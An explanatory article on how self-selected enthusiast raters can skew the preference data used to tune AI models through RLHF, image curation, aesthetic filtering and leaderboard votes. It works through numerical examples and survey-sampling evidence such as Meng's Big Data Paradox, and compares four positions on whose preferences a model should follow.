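# Self-selected raters and the drift of models tuned by enthusiast communities

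## How users' ratings shape a model, and who gives them

Developers tune many AI models on human approval. People pick the better of two chatbot answers, choose one picture out of four, or press a thumbs-up. The developer records these choices, called preference data, and uses them to make the next version produce more of what people chose. Some of this data comes from paid workers who follow written instructions. The rest comes from self-selected raters, who choose to give feedback and were not sampled or hired. Some of them are enthusiasts, people with an unusually strong interest in the product or its subject, who usually give more ratings than everyone else.

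A model also has a target population, the people whose preferences its makers mean it to serve. If the volunteers' preferences differ from the target population's, the model may end up suiting the volunteers instead. How closely it suits them depends partly on how their approval affects the model, which can happen in four main ways.

### Reward models and RLHF

The best-known way to train a model on people's ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, breaks it into three steps. First, the developer trains a model to follow requests. Next, people compare outputs, and the developer uses their comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate any output. Finally, the first model generates many outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring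 ones more likely. People judge only a small sample of outputs, and the reward model scores the rest.

Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give in this form:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

A and B are two outputs for the same request, and P(A beats B) is the chance that a rater prefers A. Their scores (the "rewards") are r(A) and r(B), and exp is the exponential function. P(A beats B) depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 for A gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The developer fits the model by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

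The formula has no term for who is doing the rating. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. When people really disagree, the score becomes a kind of average of their tastes. Halpern and colleagues rightly define that average over a rater drawn at random from the target population, but volunteers are not a random draw. The fitting procedure also adds up its errors over comparisons rather than people, so someone who judges ten pairs counts ten times as much as someone who judges one.

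With the scores in hand, the developer wants high rewards without wrecking the model, so the training objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the old model. The best solution to that trade-off has an exact form:

p′(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the request and y a possible output. The old model produces y with probability p(y | x), and the tuned model with probability p′(y | x). The reward is r(x, y), β (beta) is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). A large β keeps the model close to where it started, while a small β lets the rewards change it more. Real training only approximates this solution. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same solution without a separate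 reward model, so the result still depends on who gave the ratings.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers can reward correctness directly, without relying on anyone's taste. According to the RLHF Book, tuning on preferences mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. An enthusiast and a casual user can disagree about these qualities without either being wrong.

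### Picks, filters and votes

Approval can also change a model through curation, without any reward model. Users pick some of a model's outputs, and the picks become training data for the next model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) uses the image generator Midjourney as an example. A user types a request, Midjourney returns four images, and the user asks for a larger copy of one. JourneyDB, a dataset of Midjourney images, includes only the enlarged ones, so a model trained on it learns to imitate users' picks, even if the users didn't mean them as feedback.

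Ferbach and colleagues assume that people choose among outputs according to the Bradley–Terry model, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward). Under this assumption, a round of retraining on only the chosen outputs multiplies each output's probability by a factor that rises with its reward. When users pick from four images, that factor is always below four. As the number of options grows, the result approaches the RLHF formula with β equal to 1. A user who chooses a picture to keep is, in effect, doing a mild form of RLHF. Developers can dampen this effect by mixing in reference data (data the raters did not select), which keeps the model near a fixed distribution.

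A developer can also apply people's ratings before the model exists, by filtering the data it will train on. LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets, trained a small model to predict how people would rate an image when asked how much they liked it, from 1 to 10 (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). The ratings it learned from covered fewer than half a million images: AI-generated pictures, logos, and photographs from a photography website. LAION then ran the predictor over 2.37 billion images with English captions. About 600 million scored 5 or higher, and the makers of Stable Diffusion, an influential open image generator, trained its first version on those. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

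Developers still use predicted scores to choose training images. *MONET* (2026), an open image dataset, drops images with a predicted aesthetic score below 5.0. That cutoff and a minimum resolution left roughly 91 million of some 2.8 billion images in two web collections. *WeLM-Image* (2026) uses a scoring model that its developers trained on pairwise judgements by people or by other models, and the scores guide how training data is mixed. Filtering is hard to undo afterwards because RLHF multiplies the model's existing probabilities, so it can do little for a style that the model hardly ever produces.

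The last route applies ratings to whole models. On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site ranks models by the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives one score to each model rather than to each output. Companies also enter unreleased models under codenames and can use the votes to decide which variant to release, so votes can shape what the public gets even if no developer trains on them. Some developers may also train on the votes, because LMArena has said that it shares a percentage of its data with the companies whose models it tests.

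Companies run private versions of the same contest. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that before a release it tests a candidate model with a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The usage data cover everyone in the test, but the thumbs ratings come only from users who choose to click.

### Who joins, who rates, and how often

Volunteers supply only part of the feedback, and for chatbots often the smaller part. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed system for Meta's social chatbots. The main reward comes from comparisons by trained annotators, because the team found signals from users noisy. The team also predicts whether a user would give a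 thumbs-up or keep talking, and uses these predictions to help select training examples. Image generators rely on their users more openly. Lambert writes that Midjourney and most of its popular rivals tune their models on which image the user selected.

Where volunteers do supply the data, self-selection comes in three stages, and Midjourney shows all of them.

People who never sign up leave no ratings, so Midjourney's raters are people who already like AI images enough to visit the site, and many of them pay for it.

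Before releasing version 8, Midjourney put out a voluntary open call, *V8 Rating Party!*, asking users to look at pairs of images and choose the more beautiful one, so that the system could learn what the community wanted. It later told users in *V8.1 Updates* that their ratings were helping to improve version 8.2. Users who ignored such calls had no influence through these ratings.

Midjourney gives each of the day's top 2,000 raters an extra hour of fast image generation, according to its help page *Complete Tasks*. Only subscribers can use it, and it expires after 30 days. The prize rewards people for rating often, and it appeals most to those who already make a lot of images. Arena offers no reward, but it invites visitors to vote as many times as they like.

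According to Arena's FAQ, more voting makes its leaderboard more "reliable and representative". More votes should make the ranking more reliable, in the sense that chance affects it less, but whether they make it more representative depends on who casts them.

### A worked example: 1,000 users and two styles

Suppose an image generator with 1,000 users can draw in an ornate style or a plain one, and each rating is a choice between an image in each style. A hundred users are enthusiasts who rate ten times each, and 80% of them prefer ornate. The other 900 rate once each, and 40% of them prefer ornate.

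| Group | People | Who prefer ornate | Ratings | Ratings for ornate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Other users | 900 | 360 | 900 | 360 |
| Total | 1,000 | 440 (44%) | 1,900 | 1,160 (61%) |

Most of the 1,000 users prefer plain responses, yet ornate responses win the ratings comfortably. Everyone rated and nobody cheated, but the users who prefer ornate responses rated more often, which was enough to change the winner.

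The result can also flip when some users don't respond. If each person can rate only once, and all the enthusiasts respond but only a quarter of the other users do, ornate gets 80 votes from the enthusiasts and 90 from the 225 others who responded, for a total of 170 out of 325, or 52%.

Tuning can turn a modest majority preference into near-uniform output. Suppose the untuned model draws ornate images half the time. Under Bradley–Terry, a 61% win rate gives ornate images a reward lead of about 0.45. With that lead, the RLHF formula has the tuned model draw ornate images 61% of the time when β is 1, and 99% of the time when β is 0.1. If the ratings had matched users' preferences, with ornate images winning 44% of the time, a β of 0.1 would have produced them only 8% of the time. A gap of 17 percentage points in the ratings therefore becomes a gap of about 90 points in the output. Halpern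 and colleagues warn more generally that strong tuning can magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model.

### Biased compared with what?

Whether the 61% is biased depends on the target population. If the model is for its 1,000 users, counted equally, the ratings overstate the preference for ornate images by 17 points. If it is for enthusiasts, the ratings understate that preference, because 80% of enthusiasts want ornate images. If the company cares about the average image rather than the average user, and enthusiasts make ten times as many images as other users, then 61% is exactly right. If the company hopes to win over people who have never signed up, it needs other data, because the table doesn't cover them.

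When a model has a stated target population, drift means that its outputs move, over rounds of tuning, away from what that population would choose. Three distortions can contribute to drift.

A **composition effect** arises when the people who rate differ from those who rate less or not at all. It accounts for the entire move from 44% to 61%. The effect requires differences in both taste and how often people rate. If 40% of the enthusiasts had preferred ornate, like everyone else, their ten ratings each would have made no difference.

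**Intensification** is distortion that grows because each round of tuning pushes further in the direction the raters favour. Suppose the first round makes the images more ornate. Raters in the next round then compare two fairly ornate images, and if they again choose the more ornate one, the model moves further, perhaps past what anyone originally wanted. This could happen even if the raters were a perfect sample of the users. In the model of Ferbach and colleagues, repeating the cycle has much the same effect as lowering β.

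**Capture** means that a small group controls the outcome by rating, voting or organising far more than everyone else. The enthusiasts in the example are a tenth of the users and cast 1,000 of the 1,900 ratings, or 53%. They do not control the result, because they split 80 to 20. Their 800 ratings for ornate fall short of the 951 needed for a majority, and the other users supply the rest. If the enthusiasts all agreed to vote for ornate, it would win even if all 900 other users voted against it.

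## Four positions on learning from enthusiasts

Researchers and developers have responded to the problem of self-selected raters in four ways. Some welcome the enthusiasts' influence. Others would recruit a sample of the people the model affects. A third group would keep the volunteers but correct their data, and a fourth would let each community tune its own model, so that the raters and the target population are the same people. A developer could combine these approaches, and several of the researchers below argue for more than one.

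### Learn from the enthusiasts

Volunteers can supply data that most researchers could not afford to buy. In 2023 good human feedback was expensive, and the companies that paid for it often kept it private. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) objected in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that this left research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, to a few wealthy labs. They built a website where anyone could write requests, write the replies a good assistant would give, and rank other people's replies. More than 13,500 volunteers took part, and the team published the data for anyone to use.

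Enthusiasm also led volunteers to do hard work. Writing an assistant's reply took the most effort and often some outside research, yet many volunteers said they enjoyed it more than any other task. The team tuned models from three families on the volunteers' work. In two families, the tuned models scored about one or two points higher than untuned ones on a set of standard language tests, and in the third they scored no higher. Because those tests have right answers, they don't measure whether the volunteers' tastes matched other people's. Kilcher and colleagues warned that the data probably gave too much weight to the values of the busiest contributors.

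The founders of Chatbot Arena value volunteers' questions as well as their votes. Fixed tests go stale because their questions leak into training data, and they rarely resemble open-ended use. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sorted visitors' requests by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest of which held only 1% of requests. Some topics were very good at separating strong models from weak ones. With another model as judge, GPT-4 beat the open model Llama 2 on 97% of a sample of requests about programming games in Python, but on only 53% of those about films. Hobbyists' difficult requests can therefore reveal differences between models that don't show up on easy ones. But a site whose visitors asked only about films would have ranked the two models almost level.

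LMArena says that about 70% of each month's requests are new, so developers cannot prepare for them. It also argues that unpaid votes come from real interest, and that the site attracts experts whom labelling firms can't hire. Its scale is hard to match. In June 2026, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge a sample of the contests again, without knowing which model was which and with time to look things up. The crowd agreed with an individual student 73% to 83% of the time, and two students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The team attributed most of the gap to voters overlooking factual errors. This is decent evidence that voters notice quality, but weaker evidence about taste, because Berkeley graduate students may well like the same things as people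 who test chatbots for fun.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, want volunteers to keep supplying new data. Companies can learn continuously from their users' conversations, while outside researchers mostly work with collections that are never updated. Their browser extension records a volunteer's conversations with several chatbots and publishes them after 24 hours, unless the volunteer deletes them first. Because it records by default, it should depend less on continued enthusiasm than a site that people must keep visiting. But rating is still optional, and in a trial with ten people, only half said they had used the window for rating or deleting conversations.

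*Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for enthusiasts. Zent, Khadar and colleagues see three faults in ordinary preference data. Raters judge outputs outside any real situation. Developers usually ask people for their preferences only once, although people's standards change as they see more of what a model does. And averaging the preferences of people who disagree can produce a model that suits none of them. Members of an online community, by contrast, know what the model is for, see the consequences over time and already have ways of settling arguments.

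Zent and colleagues imagine a mental health forum with an automatic moderator. Some members want it to remove more posts for safety, while others want to keep honest accounts of illness. Ratings would produce a compromise. When the members talk, they find a rule that most can accept, which is to put a warning on posts about past struggles and remove posts that encourage harm now. More thumbs-up clicks would not have revealed that rule. Like the paper's other detailed scenarios, the example is invented, so it explains the argument without testing it. For real precedents, the researchers point to Wikipedia, whose editors have helped build and audit models that rate the quality of edits.

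Zent and colleagues want community members to help decide what researchers build, which is very different from counting the clicks of whoever turns up. They also insist that a community can refuse. They cite the forum r/changemyview, where researchers ran an unauthorized experiment with AI-generated comments.

### Recruit a sample of the people affected

A volunteer who knows the subject well may still not want what other people want. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) say that developers would ideally consult everyone a system will affect, including people who don't use it. Since developers usually can't, Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a smaller group whose feedback would lead to roughly the same model. For ways to choose that group, they look to citizens' assemblies and to stratified sampling,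 in which a researcher divides the population into groups and samples from each.

Survey statisticians have a simple reason for preferring such methods. In a random sample, a person's opinions do not affect her chance of receiving an invitation. Among volunteers they often do, because people with strong opinions are more likely to come forward. (People can also refuse an invitation, so a good sampling plan doesn't remove self-selection completely.)

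Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, put this into practice for chatbots. They criticized earlier feedback for coming from small or biased samples, often of crowdworkers or people in technology, and developers for treating that feedback as the view of a generic human. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to chatbots, often about values or controversial subjects, and to score the replies. For Britain and the United States, they matched participants to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Each score is linked to the rater's profile, so other researchers can check which people preferred which replies.

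Their opening survey suggests that the choice of raters should matter most for a model's values. Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed far more about whether a model's values should match their own, with an average of 54 and answers spread widely on both sides.

The sample is still imperfect. Participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, so they too had selected themselves, though not for their interest in chatbots. All spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues say that the sample leans towards people who are White, Western and educated. But about one participant in six had never knowingly used a language model, and a chatbot leaderboard would probably miss such people.

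It was also fairly cheap. At £9 an hour and an average of 70 minutes each, the 1,500 participants earned about £16,000 in total. They scored more than 68,000 replies, at 23p a score. Arena's 82 million votes would cost about £19 million at that price, so volunteers have a large advantage when a developer needs millions of new judgements. But cost is not a good reason never to check those judgements against a recruited sample.

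### Keep the volunteers and correct their data

A developer who knows how the volunteers differ from everyone else may be able to adjust for it. Conitzer and colleagues describe one way to do this. The developer records relevant features of each rater, such as age, country or how often they use the product, and trains a model to predict how a person with given features would score a given output. The next step is to draw up a list of N imaginary people whose features match those of the target population, and combine their predicted scores:

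r(x, y) = W(s(x, f₁, y), …, s(x, f_N, y))

As before, r(x, y) is the reward for output y to request x. The model predicts that a person with features f₁ would give this output the score s(x, f₁, y), and W is the rule for combining the scores, such as averaging them.

For the image generator's 1,000 users, the model needs only one feature, which is whether someone is an enthusiast. It learns that 80% of enthusiasts and 40% of other users prefer ornate images. With one enthusiast for every nine other users, the overall share who prefer ornate images is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%. This is the true figure, and it comes from the same 1,900 ratings that had earlier given 61%, without excluding any enthusiasts.

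The adjustment works because the example is simplified. Real developers must guess which user features matter, and they often lack that information for anonymous visitors. If only a quarter of ordinary users respond, the method also assumes that they have the same tastes as the rest. Conitzer and colleagues expect the predictions to hold only for people who resemble those in the training data, so they might not hold for people who never signed up.

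Chatbot Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, and Chiang and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to votes on the pairs that came up often. They know exactly how likely each pair was to appear because their own software chose it. The same correction can't be made for voters, because nobody knows how likely a given kind of person is to visit the site and vote. LMArena has also worked on separating the effects of tone and formatting from other reasons for a vote. This can reduce the influence of a known taste among voters, but it does not add the votes of people with other tastes.

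### Let each community tune its own model

People who disagree do not always need to share a model. Conitzer and colleagues compare them to a group choosing a restaurant, which may be better off splitting up than taking a minority somewhere they dislike. Developers could divide people in advance, for example by country, or collect everyone's feedback first and then group those who gave similar answers.

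*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to serve people who disagree. An "Overton pluralistic" model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer about as often as the target population would. A "steerable" model faithfully adopts the perspective a user selects. For the 1,000 users, the image generator could show everyone one picture in each style, draw ornate pictures 44% of the time, or draw them for the users who want them. To estimate the 44% accurately, the developer would still need a representative sample or a good correction for an unrepresentative one.

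A community with its own model is using the steerable approach, and the tools for it already exist. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists reward models fitted to individual users and Group Preference Optimization, which adapts a model to a group from little information. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, in which a general model works with several models that each represent one community, and another model combines their answers.

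This position is attractive because enthusiasts would then speak only for themselves. Zent and colleagues add that communities of a few hundred to a few hundred thousand members are varied enough to have real disagreements and small enough to discuss them.

Such a community would have to check that its model follows its rules, which may be harder than it sounds. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how closely models followed the decision-making process of particular organisations. In one area, models that differed greatly on this measure reached the right decisions about equally often. A community that checked only the decisions could therefore approve a model that made the right ones for the wrong reasons, and might not find out until an unusual case arose.

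### What are the ratings for?

Some of these proposals conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters want different things from the raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that raters can play.

In the role Coyne calls *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. OpenAI's researchers took this approach in 2022 with InstructGPT, an early model tuned by RLHF. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly by how well the raters agreed with them.

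Raters can also provide *evidence* about something the designers don't know. To learn whether a dose of medicine is safe, the designers should ask people with medical knowledge. To learn what a community finds offensive, they need either a representative group of its members or people who are unusually good at judging what the members think.

Finally, raters can have *authority*, which means the designers should accept their decision because of who the raters are, even if the designers disagree with it. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". It has this authority only if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers agree to let them decide.

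Self-selection does little harm to extension, because the designers know what they want and can ignore volunteers who want something else. It may even improve evidence about facts, since a chemist is more likely than a random adult to volunteer for questions about chemistry and to notice the mistakes. But a narrow group can still miss harms to other people, so Coyne recommends a diverse set of raters for such questions.

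With evidence about preferences, the problem is the more familiar one of an estimate that is wrong by some amount, as it was for the image generator. A developer who knows enough about the raters can reduce the error.

Self-selection would undermine the volunteers' authority even if their preferences matched the population's exactly. Their ratings would be excellent evidence, but they would still have no right to decide for people who never chose them and had no equal chance of being raters. Correcting the data doesn't create that right either. The developer may accurately predict what absent people would have said, but those people have still had no say.

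Someone who favours open voting could fairly reply that elections are also decided by the people who turn up. But each voter in an election gets one vote, and officials make some effort to tell everyone that it is happening. Arena lets people vote as often as they like, and Midjourney gives prizes to those who rate the most. If these companies wanted their users' ratings to have some democratic authority, they could start by changing those rules.

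Coyne's distinction also limits what Chatbot Arena's comparison with experts can prove. Agreement between raters is a good sign when a question has a right answer. But when developers want to know what a varied public likes, or to let that public decide, they should expect disagreement, and high agreement could just mean that the raters are alike.

Coyne recommends using different raters for different questions. Designers may settle matters of style themselves, because the product is theirs, though it may help them to know what customers like. Politically controversial questions call for a representative group with real authority. This position favors developers who learn from enthusiasts, since preference tuning mostly affects matters like style. A company that lets its keenest users decide how its pictures look may be making a commercial mistake, but it is not denying anyone a say in a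 political question.

One complication is that a thumbs-up does not show why the rater gave it, so the same click may reward a pleasant tone, a correct fact or a political opinion. Another is that companies may be tempted to present enthusiasts' choices as the public's. Coyne warns that designers who claim to follow their raters while keeping control can appear to pass on responsibility for any harm. LMArena tells visitors that their preferences have changed which models get released, which may well be true, but the companies still make the decision.

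### Who belongs to the community?

Letting communities tune their own models may not solve the problem of authority, even if it lets the people who live with the result decide, because someone still has to choose who belongs to the community. For the image generator, that choice determines which style has the majority. A developer could even count only raters as members, which would make the raters perfectly representative by definition and exclude everyone else.

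Zent and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which members of an online community gather around a shared identity and shared norms. ChatGPT's users do not qualify, but OpenAI's developer forum does. By this standard, Midjourney's subscribers are probably not one community, even if the company calls them that. There may be communities among them.

Every forum also has members who read and seldom write. Zent and colleagues admit that discussion can give more weight to the views of organisers and active contributors, and that pressure to take part may drive quieter members further away. The composition effect can therefore reappear inside the community. Forums should surely ask silent members for their views directly, at least occasionally. A forum with a list of accounts could choose some at random, which is much easier than sampling the general public.

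Newcomers are in a weaker position. In another of the paper's imaginary cases, an automatic moderator on a question-and-answer forum suddenly removes many more posts by first-time visitors. When the researchers ask established members about this, they explain that some of the visitors came from Reddit's front page and will soon leave, while others came from related forums and could help the community grow. This is useful, and the researchers could not have learned it from the numbers. But existing members are also deciding which newcomers are worth having, in a discussion that the people whose posts were removed may never see.

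Zent and colleagues think a community's written rules gain legitimacy when members can challenge them. Newcomers, including those the rules have shut out, need the same right. Otherwise the community may become more uniform, because people who dislike a new rule can leave, and those who stay will agree with it more than the original members did.

The hardest cases involve people outside the community. A model for a support forum affects people who arrive in a crisis, long before they become members. Models and data are also used outside the group that shaped them. The public used Stable Diffusion, although a fairly narrow group had supplied the ratings that guided the selection of its training images. The OpenAssistant team released its data so that other people could build on it.

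Conitzer and colleagues also warn that separate models may divide people who could have shared one, and that models with competing goals could come into conflict when they interact. They add that a national government may need a single system for all its citizens. A sensible compromise, in the spirit of Coyne's advice, would let a community choose its model's tone and local rules, and give a wider, representative group the final say on anything that seriously affects outsiders. People would still disagree about which decisions belong to which group.

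### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement depends on four questions that evidence can help to answer, though no experiment can settle who ought to decide how a model behaves.

- **Do self-selected raters want something different from other users?** If they don't, they are a bargain, and the main reason to recruit a sample is to give other people a say.
- **Does repeated tuning push a model toward extremes?** If it does, even a perfect sample of users will not prevent drift, and a community could end up with a model that its own members dislike.
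- **Do the most active members take control?** This matters most for the hope that communities can govern their own models, since a few organisers could end up speaking for everyone.
- **How much can developers repair?** If they can correct volunteers' data reliably, they have little reason to give up its scale and variety. If they can't, they need to recruit other people before they start tuning.

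## Who bothers to rate: sampling error and the record of fan ratings

Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of chance, but the next 10,000 volunteers will probably differ from other users in the same way as the first 10,000 did, so the bias from self-selection would remain.

### How a slight bias spoils a large sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for this error. In a population of N people, n of whom give one rating each, it is:

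error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

The error is the average opinion among the raters minus the average opinion in the whole population. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, which measures how much people disagree. ρ (rho) is the correlation between a person's opinion and whether that person gave a rating, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If people are equally likely to rate whatever their opinion, ρ is zero on average, and any error is due to chance.

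The formula follows from algebra, so it holds whatever people's reasons for rating, as long as raters report their real opinions. The error equals the covariance between people's opinions and whether they rate (how far the two vary together), divided by the share of people who rate, f. This covariance is the correlation between the two times their standard deviations, which are σ for opinion and √(f(1 − f)) for whether people rate. Dividing √(f(1 − f)) by f gives √((1 − f) / f), which is the same as √((N − n) / n).

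Suppose an image generator has a million users, and exactly half of them prefer ornate images to plain ones. Counting a preference for ornate as 1 and for plain as 0 makes σ equal to 0.5. If 10,000 users give one rating each and ρ is 0.005, the error is:

0.005 × √(990,000 / 10,000) × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

In the ratings, support for ornate images is 52.5%, which is 2.5 points too high. A correlation of only 0.005 here means that about 10.5 in every 1,000 people who prefer ornate images give a rating, compared with 9.5 in every 1,000 who prefer plain ones.

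The estimate from the 10,000 volunteers misses by about as much as a random sample of 400 people typically would, since the standard error of such a sample is 0.5/√400, or 2.5 points. But it looks far more trustworthy than that, because the usual formula for 10,000 answers gives a margin of error of about one point either way. The developer would report a range from 51.5% to 53.5% and rule out the true figure. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

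Suppose a campaign doubles the turnout in both groups, to 21 and 19 in every 1,000. The developer now has 20,000 ratings, of which 52.5% still favour ornate images, and a margin of error of only 0.7 points. The error hasn't changed, because ρ rises to about 0.007 as the number of raters grows. To reduce the error, the campaign would have to narrow the gap between the two groups' turnout.

When raters are volunteers, the error also depends on the size of the population, unlike in a random poll. Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup: if the cook has stirred it well, one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size. Self-selection leaves the soup unstirred. If a generator had 100 million users and 10,000 ratings, with ρ still at 0.005, the error would be 25 points, and the ratings would be about as informative as four random ones. When only one user in 10,000 rates, even that small correlation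 means that people who prefer ornate images are three times as likely to rate as the others.

Enthusiasts also tend to rate more than once, which a weighted version of the formula accounts for. All 1,000 users in the earlier example rated, so the simple version gives an error of zero. The actual error was 17 points, and it came entirely from a correlation of about 0.24 between liking ornate images and the number of ratings a person gave.

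The value of 0.005 is realistic. Meng used a large election study to estimate ρ for Americans who intended to vote for Donald Trump in 2016 and got about −0.005, so they were very slightly less likely than other voters to report their choice. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters (roughly 2.3 million people) would be about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random.

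Nobody can calculate ρ from the ratings alone, because the calculation also requires the true average, which the developer is using the ratings to estimate.

### Surveys with a known answer

Researchers rarely know the true average, but they roughly knew it for COVID-19 vaccination because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared the CDC's count with three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose.

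| Survey | Typical number of answers | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The two big surveys consistently overestimated vaccination. In April, the 250,000 weekly answers to the Facebook survey were about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The small survey was much more accurate, and its margin of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

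Unlike open polls, these surveys all used random selection. Facebook invited a random sample of its active users, and the Census Bureau invited a random sample of the households for which it had an email address or mobile number. People could still ignore the invitation, and those without a Facebook account or listed contact details never got one. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. A website where any visitor can vote takes fewer precautions than any of these surveys.

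Biased data can still rank things correctly, and a developer might argue that a leaderboard needs only the right order. Bradley and colleagues checked something similar by ranking the states by vaccination rate. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, the Facebook survey's ranking agreed with the CDC's at only 0.31 in March, but at 0.78 by May. The May ranking was decent, but in March nobody looking only at the survey could have known that its ranking was poor. Both big surveys also overestimated how quickly vaccination was rising.

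Bradley and colleagues attribute part of the error to education. Graduates were more likely both to answer and to have had the vaccine, and the Facebook survey didn't adjust for this. The Census Bureau adjusted for education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. To compare the effects of recruitment and adjustment, the researchers took one wave of the Ipsos survey from March and adjusted it only for age and gender, the main personal details used in Facebook's adjustment. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high at the time, so most of the difference must have come from how the surveys found people.

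Surveys in other countries had the same trouble. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with about 25,000 answers a week was off by 37% on average, and one with 2,700 by 14%. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official records for people aged 18 to 59. Half of the surveys were wrong by 9.8 points or more, and most of the clear errors were overestimates. A small sample doesn't guarantee quality either. Bradley and colleagues looked at three more small or medium-sized American surveys, and two missed the CDC's figure.

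These results show how badly voluntary response can bias a survey, but they don't show that it biases ratings of pictures or chatbots as much. People who answer health surveys may well be unusually careful about their health, which would tie their answers closely to their decision to respond. The link between liking ornate images and rating them could be weaker or much stronger. To measure it, researchers need ratings from people who wouldn't normally give them.

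### The songs people choose to rate

In 2006 Yahoo ran an internet radio service called LaunchCast, whose listeners could rate each song from one to five. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues invited listeners to rate ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000, each with a 30-second clip (*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, 2007). They then compared these ratings with those the same people had already chosen to give to songs on that list. Nearly 36,000 people took part, and the main comparison covered the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten of the songs.

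Scores of four and five were many times rarer for the random songs than for the songs listeners had chosen to rate. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) describes the same contrast in later work with the Yahoo data. The most common score for the chosen songs was one, followed by five, while for random songs each score was less common than the one below it.

The survey probably did not make people harsher. In about 1,700 cases, someone had rated the same song both in the survey and in ordinary use, and the two scores mostly agreed. About 65% of listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Asked about particular cases, 94% said that they "very often" rated songs they loved and 78% songs they hated, but only 37% said this of songs that left them neutral. The service added a second kind of selection by using people's ratings to decide what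 to play them, so they heard more of what they already liked.

This experiment compares people with themselves. It shows that a person's voluntary ratings misrepresent that person's tastes, but it can't show whether raters differ from non-raters, since everyone in it was a volunteer. Meng's formula covers both problems because its "population" can be either users or all user-song pairs.

The distinction matters for AI models because some ways of collecting ratings avoid only one of the two problems. Before version 8, Midjourney asked its users to compare pairs of images that its system supplied. Users could not save their ratings for pictures they loved or hated, but they still decided whether to take part. A thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer has both problems, because the user decides whether to rate and which answers to rate.

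Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, used the songs to show how selection can mislead developers checking their work. They trained several models to predict ratings, using only songs that listeners had chosen to rate. Some models assumed that the other ratings were missing at random. Others allowed for the possibility that people's opinions affected which songs they rated.

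The researchers then tested the models in two ways. In the usual test, on songs that listeners had chosen to rate but the models had not seen, a simple model that ignored selection made the best predictions. On the random songs, the models that allowed for selection beat it. Marlin and Zemel argue that the random songs make the better test, because a recommender has to predict what people will think of things they haven't rated.

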